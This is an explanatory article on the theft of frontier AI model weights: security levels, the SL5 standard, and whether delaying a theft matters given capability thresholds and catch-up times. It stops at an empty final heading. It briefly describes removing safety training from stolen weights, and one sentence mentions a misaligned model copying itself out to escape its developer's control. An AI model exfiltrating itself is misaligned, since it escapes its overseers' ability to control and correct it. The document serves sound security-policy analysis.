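# Capability thresholds and the timing of AI model weight theft

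## What weight theft is and what delaying it means

A large AI model is a file of numbers called the model weights. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Everything the trained model can do, from writing code to planning an attack on a network, depends on the final values of these weights. Weight theft is the copying of that file by someone the developer has not authorised to have it. The most capable thieves are states, and the most valuable targets are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, whether or not the public can use them yet.

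### Why a stolen copy works

Running a model costs far less than training one, which is why the weights are worth stealing. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, reads the next piece of a word off the result, and repeats. None of this requires the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power, which the report put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), although running thousands of copies at once would take a great many chips. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. This is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. For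 training a comparable model from scratch, the report cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though these models and prices are now old.

Developers can slow the theft of frontier weights by capping the outgoing connection, because the files are so large. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte out of a building at one megabyte per second takes nearly twelve days, which gives the security team time to notice the theft. The cap does not protect copies held elsewhere, and Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, mentioned that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops.

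A stolen copy of a commercial model would refuse the same requests as the original until its new owner retrained it. The refusals come from a late stage of training that further adjusts the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods: training the model a little more on harmful examples, undoing the earlier safety training, or deleting the parts of the code that block harmful uses. Other safeguards, such as traffic filters and staff who close suspicious accounts, are separate from the weights and protect only the developer's own systems, so a thief running the model elsewhere avoids them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also distribute the model at scale with its safeguards removed.

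Protection survives theft better if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, because the model never learned it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering is promising for knowledge of pathogens, for example, but much less so where the dangerous ability is programming skill, because customers are paying for that skill.

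Most of what researchers know about what happens after weights leave a developer's control comes from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that once users have the file, the developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor its use. The same is true of a stolen file, though fewer people will probably have it, because a state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Theft also differs from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation copies much of the model's ability without taking its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese firms of distillation.

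### Security Levels

RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it should stop.

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort and no particular interest in this target.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders.
- SL4 stops most of the standard operations of leading state-level institutions, such as intelligence services.
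- SL5 has a plausible chance of stopping the operations to which those same institutions give top priority.

Companies do not publish which security level they have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. A year earlier, RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years.

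The current definition of the top level, SL5, comes from the task force's March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). The draft describes a security posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. Such an attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access their state has built up over decades. The draft prescribes, among other measures, a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights sit in enclaves, each confined to a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Each company would use its own capability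 thresholds to choose which models need it.

The phrase "could plausibly thwart" is deliberately modest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimates that this level of security would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing China from stealing the weights for two years, even if the theft were one of the state's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. If the risk were constant, the chance of theft would be 0.4 to 0.9 percent each month, and 19 to 36 percent over four years for the same model under the same security. In practice the risk would change, since attackers learn and the weights may become more valuable. Greenblatt's estimate may also be too optimistic. A practitioner with experience of formal security work replied that it was not reasonable to expect two years of protection against such an attacker for a file in use.

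Security at every level changes the odds of theft over a period, so delaying theft usually means making it less likely in any given month. For example, a company that runs a 10 percent risk of losing its weights each month (an invented figure) reaches even odds of having lost them in just under seven months. If it halves the monthly risk, it reaches even odds after thirteen and a half months. The weights could still be stolen at any time, but the probable date of theft is more than half a year later.

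### What is publicly known of actual thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. They noted other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. In a talk, Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design, which was a serious theft, though not of weights.

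RAND counts at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which a model then among the world's best leaked beyond recall. The candidates are a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving its model to outside researchers on request, which may be why the incident counts as a leak. Whether a copy was leaked or stolen matters little to what an unauthorised holder can do with it, but neither leak is much evidence of how well states can break into a guarded data centre.

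A more recent case comes closer. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed that a breach in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, identifies the incomplete models as weights. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group rather than a state, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, and Fireworks is a hosting firm, not a frontier developer. The month Fireworks took to correct its first notice is more instructive. When it told customers about the breach on 7 October, it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets, 林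 reports.

The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. A criminal who wants money will often make the theft known, but an intelligence service gains by keeping it secret. The company may not detect the theft, or may not disclose it.

### Three dates

People who argue about a few months of delay often count from different starting points. A new model's weights exist once training ends. The company's staff then start using the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. Customers get access later, at release, when outsiders learn what the model can do. Suppose training ends in January, internal use starts in February and release follows in June. A theft in March would seem early to customers, who have not yet heard of the model, but the security team would already have been guarding the weights for two months.

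Theft becomes possible at the first of these dates, because the thief needs only the file, not anything the company does with it later. In practice the danger starts a little sooner. Developers save unfinished weights during training so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and a copy saved near the end may have most of the finished model's ability. This is why the network that Thiergart and colleagues specify covers training and internal use. Their main example of a company that needs SL5 is one approaching fully automated AI research, where a model's value comes increasingly from its work inside the company rather than from selling access to it. Such a company might use its best model for a long time before releasing it, or might never release it.

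A state can still steal a model while a company delays its release for safety reasons. The delay therefore lengthens the period in which a state could already have the model while hospitals, banks and software makers don't know they should prepare for it. Unless the company warns them, they will start preparing only when the model is released.

Delaying a theft can also change which model the thief gets. A spy with lasting access may take each new model as it appears. A thief who breaks in only once, and whom better security delays from March to September, may get a better model than the one he would have stolen in March. He still goes six months without the ability the March model would have given him, and whether that matters to him depends on what the ability is.

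### Thresholds, catching up and preparing

An example with door locks illustrates the remaining ideas. Suppose nearly every door in a town has a five-pin lock, and a toolmaker spends a year improving an electric lock pick. Versions that can set only three or four pins open none of these locks. The next version sets five and opens nearly every door in town. Each version sets one more pin than the last, but the pick is useless to a burglar until it can set all five.

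A capability threshold is a level of ability, like the fifth pin, at which an improvement in the model produces a disproportionately large change in what its holder can do. The threshold is decisive if crossing it gives the holder a large military, cyber-offensive or economic advantage over those who have not crossed it. Catch-up time is how long a rival needs to match a given model's ability without stealing the weights. In the town, it is the time a burglar would take to build a five-pin pick himself. Preparation time is how long defenders need, once someone has crossed the threshold, to make the new ability of little use to an attacker. In the town, it is the time the townspeople take to change their locks.

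Suppose the householders need twelve weeks to change their locks. A burglar who steals the pick in week one can use it for eleven weeks. If the toolmaker buys a better safe and the theft comes in week nine, the burglar has only three weeks, so the delay spares the town eight weeks of burglary. But if he can finish his own pick by week four, he has eight weeks whatever the toolmaker does, and the safe spares the town only three. If changing the locks takes three years, the safe shortens the burglar's run from 155 weeks to 147, which few householders would notice. And if the pick in the safe can set only four pins, too few to open the town's locks, the date of the theft makes no difference.

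Suppose a state steals a frontier model's weights a few months later than it otherwise would. The defender's gain depends on whether real models cross thresholds like the fifth pin and, when they do, on how those few months compare with the catch-up time and the preparation time.

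## The view that a few months of delay matter little

A stolen model goes out of date. Some people who think about AI security conclude that postponing a theft by a few months achieves little, and at its fullest their argument has five steps:

1. Models improve steadily, by about the same amount each month.
2. A stolen copy stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while the frontier moves on.
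3. The thief's own models keep improving too, and so do open-weight models. Within months one of them matches the stolen copy.
4. Security strong enough to hold off a state slows down the developer's research.
5. So a developer who buys a few months of delay pays a high price to keep the thief from something he would soon have had anyway.

Some people accept one of these steps without accepting all the rest. A person can agree that stolen models become outdated quickly and still want strong security, or can think strong security is hopeless no matter how valuable the model is.

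### A worked example

Suppose the frontier gains one unit of ability a month and stands at 20 today. The thief's own best model is seven months behind, at 13, and improves at the same speed. If he steals the frontier model today, he jumps from 13 to 20, a gain of seven units. Three months later his own engineers have reached 16, so the stolen copy is only four units better than their model. After seven months they reach 20 and he has no further use for the stolen copy. By then the frontier is at 27, and he is seven months behind again.

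Suppose better security delays the thief by three months. He has only his own models in the meantime, but the model he then steals is at 23. He gains seven units, as before, and the gain again lasts seven months.

| Month | Frontier | Thief's own best model | Best model he has if he steals in month 0 | Best model he has if he steals in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
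| 5 | 25 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| 7 | 27 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| 10 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

In month five the delayed thief is better off, with a model at 23 instead of the 20 he would have had from the earlier theft. Over the whole period the two thefts give him the same benefit, an average advantage of three and a half units for seven months. With the delay, he gets everything three months later.

The lag also limits what security can achieve, since even a thief who never gets in stays only seven months behind. A shorter lag makes a theft less valuable both because the thief gains less and because the gain runs out sooner. If open-weight models are only three and a half months behind the frontier, he can download one of those, and stealing gains him half as many units for half as long, or a quarter of the total.

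Copying also takes time. At the cap of one megabyte per second mentioned earlier, a ten-terabyte file would take 116 days to copy. The thief who is seven months behind would finish with a copy nearly four months old, only about three units better than his own best model by then. A thief who was three months behind would have built a better model himself before the transfer ended.

In one respect, the example makes the argument look stronger than it is. It assumes the stolen copy stays unchanged, but a thief with good engineers would train it further, so it would fall behind the frontier more slowly.

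### What a thief would want the weights for

How much the ageing of stolen weights matters depends on the thief's purpose. Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hastily written overview, covers seven possible motives, several of which turn out to be weak.

Stealing a model would not earn much money. A state such as Russia could not profit from selling public access to it, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If the model was still unreleased, its developer could release it and undercut the thief. Banerjee doubts that a copy would be worth the $100 million or more that another government might pay for it. The buyer would have the same trouble making money from customers, and if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the stolen weights add little to what the buyer can download for free.

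The weights would also teach the thief little about how to build the next model, Banerjee argues, because they reveal the architecture but not much else about the developer's methods. An exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since the thief could question it about them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets too. This complicates the steady-progress argument, because those secrets could speed up the thief's work on its own models long after the stolen copy was obsolete. But it is a reason to protect the secrets, which delaying the theft of the weights alone would not do.

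The objection that stolen models become outdated is weaker if the thief wants to strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, because a model that can do this work today can still do it next year. Someone who thinks delay matters little would reply that an open-weight model could also do it by next year, so the thief gains only the months in between.

Two of the motives for theft that Banerjee describes have little to do with states. Activists might publish the weights on principle, which a government would probably avoid because of the diplomatic consequences of being caught. A misaligned model might also copy itself out to escape its developer's control.

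The competitive motive that Banerjee takes most seriously is early access to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a model called GPT-8, which it uses only internally and which makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole GPT-8 could use it in its own laboratories and might leap ahead. The worked example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the thief's own models improve at the same speed with or without the stolen copy. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model may not be especially valuable to steal if it does not speed up research.

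### What strong security costs

A small gain would still be worth having if strict security did little to slow research. Dan Braun, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2025 that many people in the field badly underestimate how much it would slow them down. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running many experiments or using certain tools, and a false alarm could lock someone out of a workspace until a colleague cleared it. They could not take large amounts of data out of an experiment because it might reveal too much about the weights. They would see fewer results from other teams and have fewer people to discuss ideas with. They also could not freely use the newest model to speed up their own work, and this restriction would hold them back more as models get better at research.

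Braun thinks the damage might be worse for safety research than for capabilities research. Much safety work consists of testing how the most capable model available reacts, and giving many people that kind of access raises the risk of theft. Some security measures may also create new weaknesses. A company that distrusts outside software can write its own, but new tools with few users tend to contain undiscovered flaws.

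Braun does not estimate the size of the slowdown but still wants companies to accept it, because they are developing a technology that could do extreme harm. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), draws a different conclusion from a similar assessment. Karnofsky works at the AI developer Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy on which safeguards more capable models need. Readers generally took the old version to mean that Anthropic would protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached certain capabilities, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or doing something equivalent. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much while its competitors continued. He also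 worries that concentrating on the weights led the company to neglect duller measures that would help against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which is a reason to be cautious about his view of what Anthropic should do. His estimate of the difficulty is easier to accept because Braun, writing from outside the big developers, also thought those developers were at least several years from this level of security.

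Even a company that did everything needed to secure its weights might not delay the thief. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. He argues that if three of them somehow make their weights impossible to steal, a state will steal from one of the other seven, so there is almost no safety benefit until all ten are secure. In the worked example, if the second-best company is one month behind the leader and easy to steal from, perfect security at the leader sets the thief back by only one unit. Karnofsky contrasts this with protection against sabotage, where each company that keeps its model free of tampering gives the world one more model it can rely on.

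Security might also do harm outside the company. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning a race is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model. Good security makes a lead last longer, so it could encourage countries to race harder for one. The post does not claim that this effect is likely or that it would outweigh the benefits of security.

### "Security doomers" and Brundage's reply

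In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, half-jokingly uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth the effort. He calls this view reasonable and sets out the case for it at some length.

Attackers need to succeed only once, have many ways in, and can spend enormous sums. The Stuxnet cyberattack reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and Iran failed to keep saboteurs out of its enrichment plant at Natanz despite serious efforts to secure it. AI companies have staff who complain about two-factor authentication, and they cannot require security clearances for everyone because many of their most important researchers are not citizens. In early 2025, when Brundage was writing, no company was more than a few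 months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, so a measure that slowed research by, say, 50 percent would be untenable.

The worked example supports this last point. A developer working at half speed gains half a unit a month while its rival gains a whole one, so a seven-month lead disappears in fourteen months without any theft, and a three-month lead over a domestic competitor disappears in six. Brundage's 50 percent is hypothetical, though, and he says that most individual measures slow work far less.

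Brundage responds by proposing that companies protect fewer things. Research ideas are very hard to keep secret, since an employee can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two. Weights are too large to memorize, and hardly anyone, even inside the company, needs direct access to the file. Researchers mostly need to run or adjust the model, and they can do both through a controlled interface that doesn't expose the weights. Brundage compares protecting weights this way to protecting the private keys behind secure websites, which their owners routinely keep from thieves even though billions of people depend on them every day. A company could also apply stricter controls to only its most sensitive models.

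He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing the tools. His priorities include published designs for secure interfaces, so that each company doesn't have to invent its own, and confidential computing, meaning hardware that keeps data protected while a chip is processing it. He reports that confidential computing did not yet work at the size of commercial models. Thiergart and colleagues similarly call for "productivity-optimised" data-centre standards, meaning strict standards that hinder researchers as little as possible.

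Brundage also responds to the objection that rivals can copy a model cheaply anyway. In early 2025 many people believed that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had matched OpenAI's o1 model for a few million dollars. Brundage answers that the total cost was much higher, and that future models will cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to train. Proponents of the steady-progress argument count the months a thief saves but ignore the money. A state that cannot afford such a training run may never catch up by its own efforts unless someone publishes a comparable model, so it is misleading to call it seven months behind. Brundage's reply is weaker for a rich rival such as China, which can pay for its own training runs and is the thief that most people in this debate have in mind.

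Brundage's case against the doomers is convincing on one point, that protecting the weights need not cost as much as protecting everything. But he only sketches how to do it. About a year later, Karnofsky, who worked at a company that had tried some of these measures, was still pessimistic about stopping the strongest attackers soon.

### The premise about months

Brundage and his opponents agree on a good deal. He would reserve the strictest protection for the few models that deserve it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants far stronger security, was blunter in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He asked who cares if someone steals the weights of GPT-4, because he wanted to protect the much more capable systems to come. Both men think some models are worth far more to a thief than others, even allowing for their age.

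The argument that a few months matter little requires each month of progress to be worth about as much as any other. The worked example has this assumption built in because it measures ability in equal units. Going from 13 to 20 is worth as much to the thief as going from 16 to 23, so it hardly matters which seven units he steals, or when. If the step from 19 to 20 were worth more than all the others together, a thief who stole in month zero would have it at once, but one who had to wait until month three would not.

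## The view that a threshold can make the same months decisive

Someone who accepts nearly all of the steady-progress argument can still think that delaying a theft by three months matters a great deal, if one improvement is far more important than the rest. Such an improvement might turn a model that helps hackers into one that can hack power stations by itself. A state that steals the weights just after that improvement gets an ability its own models lack, and can use it against people who have not prepared for it.

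The argument starts when the best model crosses a decisive threshold. At first only its developer has the new ability, because rivals need time to build a comparable model. Defenders begin to prepare, for instance by repairing their software, but need months to finish. During those months the ability is both rare and dangerous, so a theft does the most harm at the beginning and hardly any at the end.

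Governments have spent heavily to delay a rival by a few months. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) estimate that the Stuxnet attack set back Iran's nuclear programme by about six months, and they point out that delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a weapon than it would have been afterwards. Stuxnet slowed Iran's own work, not a theft, and Axelrod and Iliev leave open how much the attackers gained in the end. But the attackers evidently thought that half a year mattered when the other side was close to a threshold.

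### Counting the exposed months

A small formula shows when a delay helps. Count time in months from the day the leading model crosses the threshold. The exposure that a theft adds is then

max(0, min(catch-up time, preparation time) − month of theft).

The added danger from a theft ends when the thief could have built the model himself or when the defenders are ready, whichever comes first. It cannot begin before the theft, so the formula subtracts the month of the theft from the month the danger ends. If the result is negative, the theft came too late to add any danger, and the formula counts it as zero. The formula is this reference's own simplification, not a published model, and the numbers below are illustrative.

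Suppose the defenders need five months to prepare. The table compares a thief who would need eight months to build his own model with one who would need only three.

| Month of theft | Months of exposure added, catch-up time 8 | Months of exposure added, catch-up time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying the slower thief from month 1 to month 4 spares the defenders three months of exposure. The same delay to the faster thief spares them two, because from month 3 to month 5 they still face danger from a model he built himself, which better security at the leading company would not have prevented. Delaying either thief from month 6 to month 9 does not reduce their exposure.

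The formula counts every exposed month equally, which probably understates the harm of an early theft. If the defenders repair a fifth of their systems each month, four fifths are still open at month 1 and one fifth at month 4. When each month is weighted by the share of systems still open, the slower thief adds the equivalent of 1.6 fully exposed months by stealing in month 1, and 0.1 by stealing in month 4. The three-month delay then removes about 94 percent of the harm, compared with 75 percent when every month counts equally.

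In practice, security changes only the odds of a theft. At the invented risk of 10 percent a month used earlier, the chance of losing the weights within five months of the crossing is 41 percent. Halving the monthly risk lowers that chance to 23 percent and cuts the expected exposure for the slower thief from about 1.1 months to 0.6.

Preparation time also includes any months before the defenders know they should prepare. If the company keeps the new model secret for two months, five months of repairs end in month 7. A theft by the slower thief in month 1 then adds six months of exposure instead of four.

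### Advantages that end and advantages that last

The formula suits an ability that stops being useful once defenders are ready. Finding software flaws is the clearest case, because an exploit fails once someone repairs the flaw. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first frontier models with a dangerous ability and the point when bad actors have it too. Defenders have to prepare during this time. Toner is writing mainly about terrorists, who would have to wait, often a couple of years, for the ability to become cheap, while a state that steals the weights does not have to wait. She also warns that the buffer may be too short even without a theft.

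Sometimes defenders cannot realistically be ready in time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives countermeasures against an engineered virus as a possible example. The preparation time in the formula is then very long, so only the thief's catch-up time limits how much exposure a theft adds.

Even a temporary advantage can do lasting damage. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, thought that whether a stolen model soon loses its value depends on the thief's purpose. In economic competition, the arrival of better models matters, though a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. For catastrophic misuse, his main worry, better models elsewhere make no difference. The thief may need the stolen model only briefly, since someone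 who has obtained a recipe for a weapon no longer needs the model that supplied it.

Spies can also use a short advantage to gain access that outlasts it. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers planted backdoors in the networks of 18,000 organisations and exploited more than 200 of them. Nevo reports an estimate that they had undetected access for about 14 months. If the hackers had used a stolen model to find the way in, fixing the original flaw would not have removed them.

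The formula works least well for an advantage that grows. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about a world in which only the United States and its allies had the best models. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help build better ones, though he offered this only as a possibility.

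If a stolen model lets the thief do research 50 percent faster, he does eighteen weeks' work in twelve weeks, and he keeps the extra six weeks of progress after the stolen copy is obsolete. Delaying the theft by twelve weeks permanently denies him those six weeks.

If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead can grow. Suppose two countries stand at 110 and 100 on some scale of ability, and both improve by 10 percent a month. A year later they are at 345 and 314. The second country is still only one month behind, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 31. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to stop the other country from catching up, for example by disabling its weapons or its data centres.

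Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Achieving that ability costs less every year, so delay does little more than give people time to prepare. A frontier target is the most capable system at any given time. Toner says that the case for relying on adaptation does not apply to frontier targets. However much repair work a government does in hospitals and power stations, it still has to worry about a rival whose research is going three times as fast.

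### How supporters make the case

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives one of the best-known versions of this view. It says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April, could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic also predicts that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding flaws or coordinating drones, a government could field it in "weeks, not years".

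The example is worse for defenders than a theft would be. A thief gets the model after its developer, who may already be using it with partners to repair software. If a Chinese company had reached the threshold first and kept quiet, American defenders might not have known they had anything to prepare for.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and after an advance comparable to Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster and breaks into infrastructure around the world, and the democracies get no security advantage from having built the technology first.

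Anthropic's recommendations deal with chips and distillation, and the paper does not discuss how long to delay a theft of weights. The second scenario also makes the paper awkward to cite in favour of short delays, because in it the United States gets almost nothing from a lead of a few months. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The paper is better evidence that Anthropic values a lead of one or two years than that it thinks three months would settle anything. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

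Ryan Greenblatt imagines a company that builds a model for commercial reasons and finds that it speeds up AI research, perhaps tenfold. Security is weak, and China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft. But China's research is now moving much faster, and the United States rushes to build AI far more capable than humans to stay ahead. Greenblatt argues that if extreme security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations, so it could have taken longer over the most dangerous steps.

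Another participant in the same discussion tried to quantify the leader's problem. The leader has a model that does 90 percent of the work of AI research, and at full speed it could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in about eight months. Its rival has a fifth as much computing power. If the rival steals the model, it will probably need years to do the same, but the leader can't be sure and must allow for as little as five months. If the rival must first build a comparable model of its own, which would probably take at least a year, the leader can count on 17 months, long enough to use more than half of its computing power for safety and still have time to negotiate.

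In this example, the theft does harm even if the rival never comes close to winning, because it makes the leader afraid to slow down. Each month that security prevents the theft adds about a month to the shortest time the leader must plan for. However, the numbers are guesses, and they depend on the assumption that the leader would use the extra time for safety.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, makes the same point about incentives. If thieves can immediately steal a model that greatly accelerates research, he argues, its developer cannot give safety much priority without losing the race. He has in mind a model that makes employees ten times faster, though he expects overall progress to become only about three times faster because AI research depends more on computing power than on labour. When he wrote, Stein-Perlman did not think companies needed the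 strongest security (SL5) yet, but he wanted them to start preparing because a company that waited until it had such a model would probably need at least a couple of years to reach it.

### The thief with one chance

Delay can backfire if a thief has only one chance. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, includes such a case. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights of a leading American model, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. It can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. In the story, China waits and steals Agent-2, which triples the pace of the developer's research, compared with a doubling from the latest version of Agent-1.

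Now suppose the thief would otherwise have stolen the weights two months before a crossing, using his one chance on a model below the threshold. A three-month delay moves the theft to month 1. With the slower thief from the table, the defenders then face four months of exposure that they would have avoided with weaker security.

A thief who knows he has one chance may wait for the better model anyway, in which case delay does not change which model he takes. Axelrod and Iliev studied this choice for any secret way into a computer system. In their model, persistence is the probability that an unused way in will still work in the next period, and stealth is the probability that it will still work after someone has used it. The attacker sees the current stakes and decides whether to act or wait for higher stakes.

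In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and exploiting a weakness halves its chance of surviving. If persistence, the chance that an unused weakness survives, is only 10 percent, the attacker does best to act at once, even on a one. If it is 100 percent, the attacker should wait for a four or higher. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that patience is worthwhile when stealth is low, persistence is high, and a few rare events matter far more than the rest. Stealing a large file that can be taken only once, from a company that might soon cross a threshold, meets the conditions on stealth and rare events. Whether persistence is high depends on how often the company finds and closes its weaknesses.

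Security can therefore lead a thief either to wait or to steal now. Suppose today's model is worth 1 to him and the model that crosses the threshold in six months will be worth 10. If his access has a 90 percent chance of lasting through each month, waiting is worth 5.3 on average, so he waits. If the company looks for intruders more actively and the chance falls to 60 percent, waiting is worth less than 0.5, so he does better to steal today's model. In *AI 2027*, Russia waits too long and gets nothing, though its spies had also infiltrated the wrong places.

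This calculation assumes that the thief can predict when AI models will cross the threshold. The attacker in Axelrod and Iliev's model likewise knows today's stakes and how often larger ones occur. Their model does not cover stakes that follow a path over time, as they do when AI models keep improving. A thief who cannot tell where the threshold is may simply steal when he can, and delaying him could then mean he steals a model that is worse for the defender to lose.

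A thief still gains from stealing a model below the threshold. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that stealing Agent-1 would have made China's research nearly 50 percent faster, which would shorten its catch-up time for everything that followed. The thief may also get another chance. One reader who commented on the scenario before its release thought that China would probably have stolen the weights again after Agent-2. This objection is a good reason not to rely on a brief increase in security that ends just after a model crosses the threshold. It gives little reason to prefer weak security, since no defender could count on the thief to come early.

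### Whether secure weights encourage racing

The worry that strong security encourages countries to race is also more serious if thresholds are real, because secure weights then make winning more valuable and losing more frightening. A participant in the discussion with Greenblatt added that a country that cannot steal its rival's model also cannot check how good that model is. If each side sees a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead, both may speed up, and each will take the other's effort as confirmation. He thought the most stable arrangement might be for the major powers to be able to use each other's models.

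Greenblatt replied that companies will build the dangerous model for commercial reasons whether or not anyone can steal it. The choice is then whether to install strong security before the theft or afterwards, when the thief is already using the stolen copy to compete. Other participants doubted the comparison with counting an opponent's nuclear weapons, which tells a country what it faces without giving it any weapons. Stealing a model also gives the thief a working copy, which can be used to build the next model. Countries might instead let each other test their models through a controlled connection, but it would be hard for a country to prove that the model being tested was its best.

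Greenblatt's reply counters the idea that insecure weights would stop a race, but it does not show that secure weights do nothing to intensify one. Some people in China already dislike the idea of an American company keeping the best AI to itself. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But Liu's stated reason for joining what he calls an arms race is that other companies will carry on whatever he does, and that would be just as true if everyone's weights were easy to steal.

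Anthropic takes the opposite view of what makes a race dangerous, arguing in *2028* that companies and governments will cut corners on safety when they are closely matched, so a secure lead should make them more careful. Whether it does depends on how the leader uses the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risks if developers used it to make AI safer, so the head of at least one leading company says he would use the time that way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes slowing development and working with China on safety. But it still supports keeping the export controls and preventing authoritarian states from building AI first, which would give a Chinese government that read both essays some reason to hurry.

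The racing objection and the case for delay both depend on the premise that a few months of sole possession can decide a conflict. If they can, countries have more reason to race for those months and to keep a thief from sharing them. If those months are worth little, a short delay adds little reason to race, so someone who thinks that delaying a theft achieves nothing cannot also object that it will set off a race. For those who think delay achieves a great deal, the objection is a reason to combine security with some way for rivals to check on each other. IFP recommends both, asking the US government to develop guidelines for protecting weights and to prepare verification measures with China.

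## The view that holding the weights is seldom decisive

Some computer scientists and political scientists doubt an assumption that both sides of the argument so far share, that a thief benefits from a model as soon as he has it. They think a country gains power from AI by using it widely and well, which takes chips, trained people and institutions that have reorganised around it, and the weights supply none of these. On this view, possessing a model is not decisive by itself at almost any level of ability.

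### Why new technologies take decades to matter

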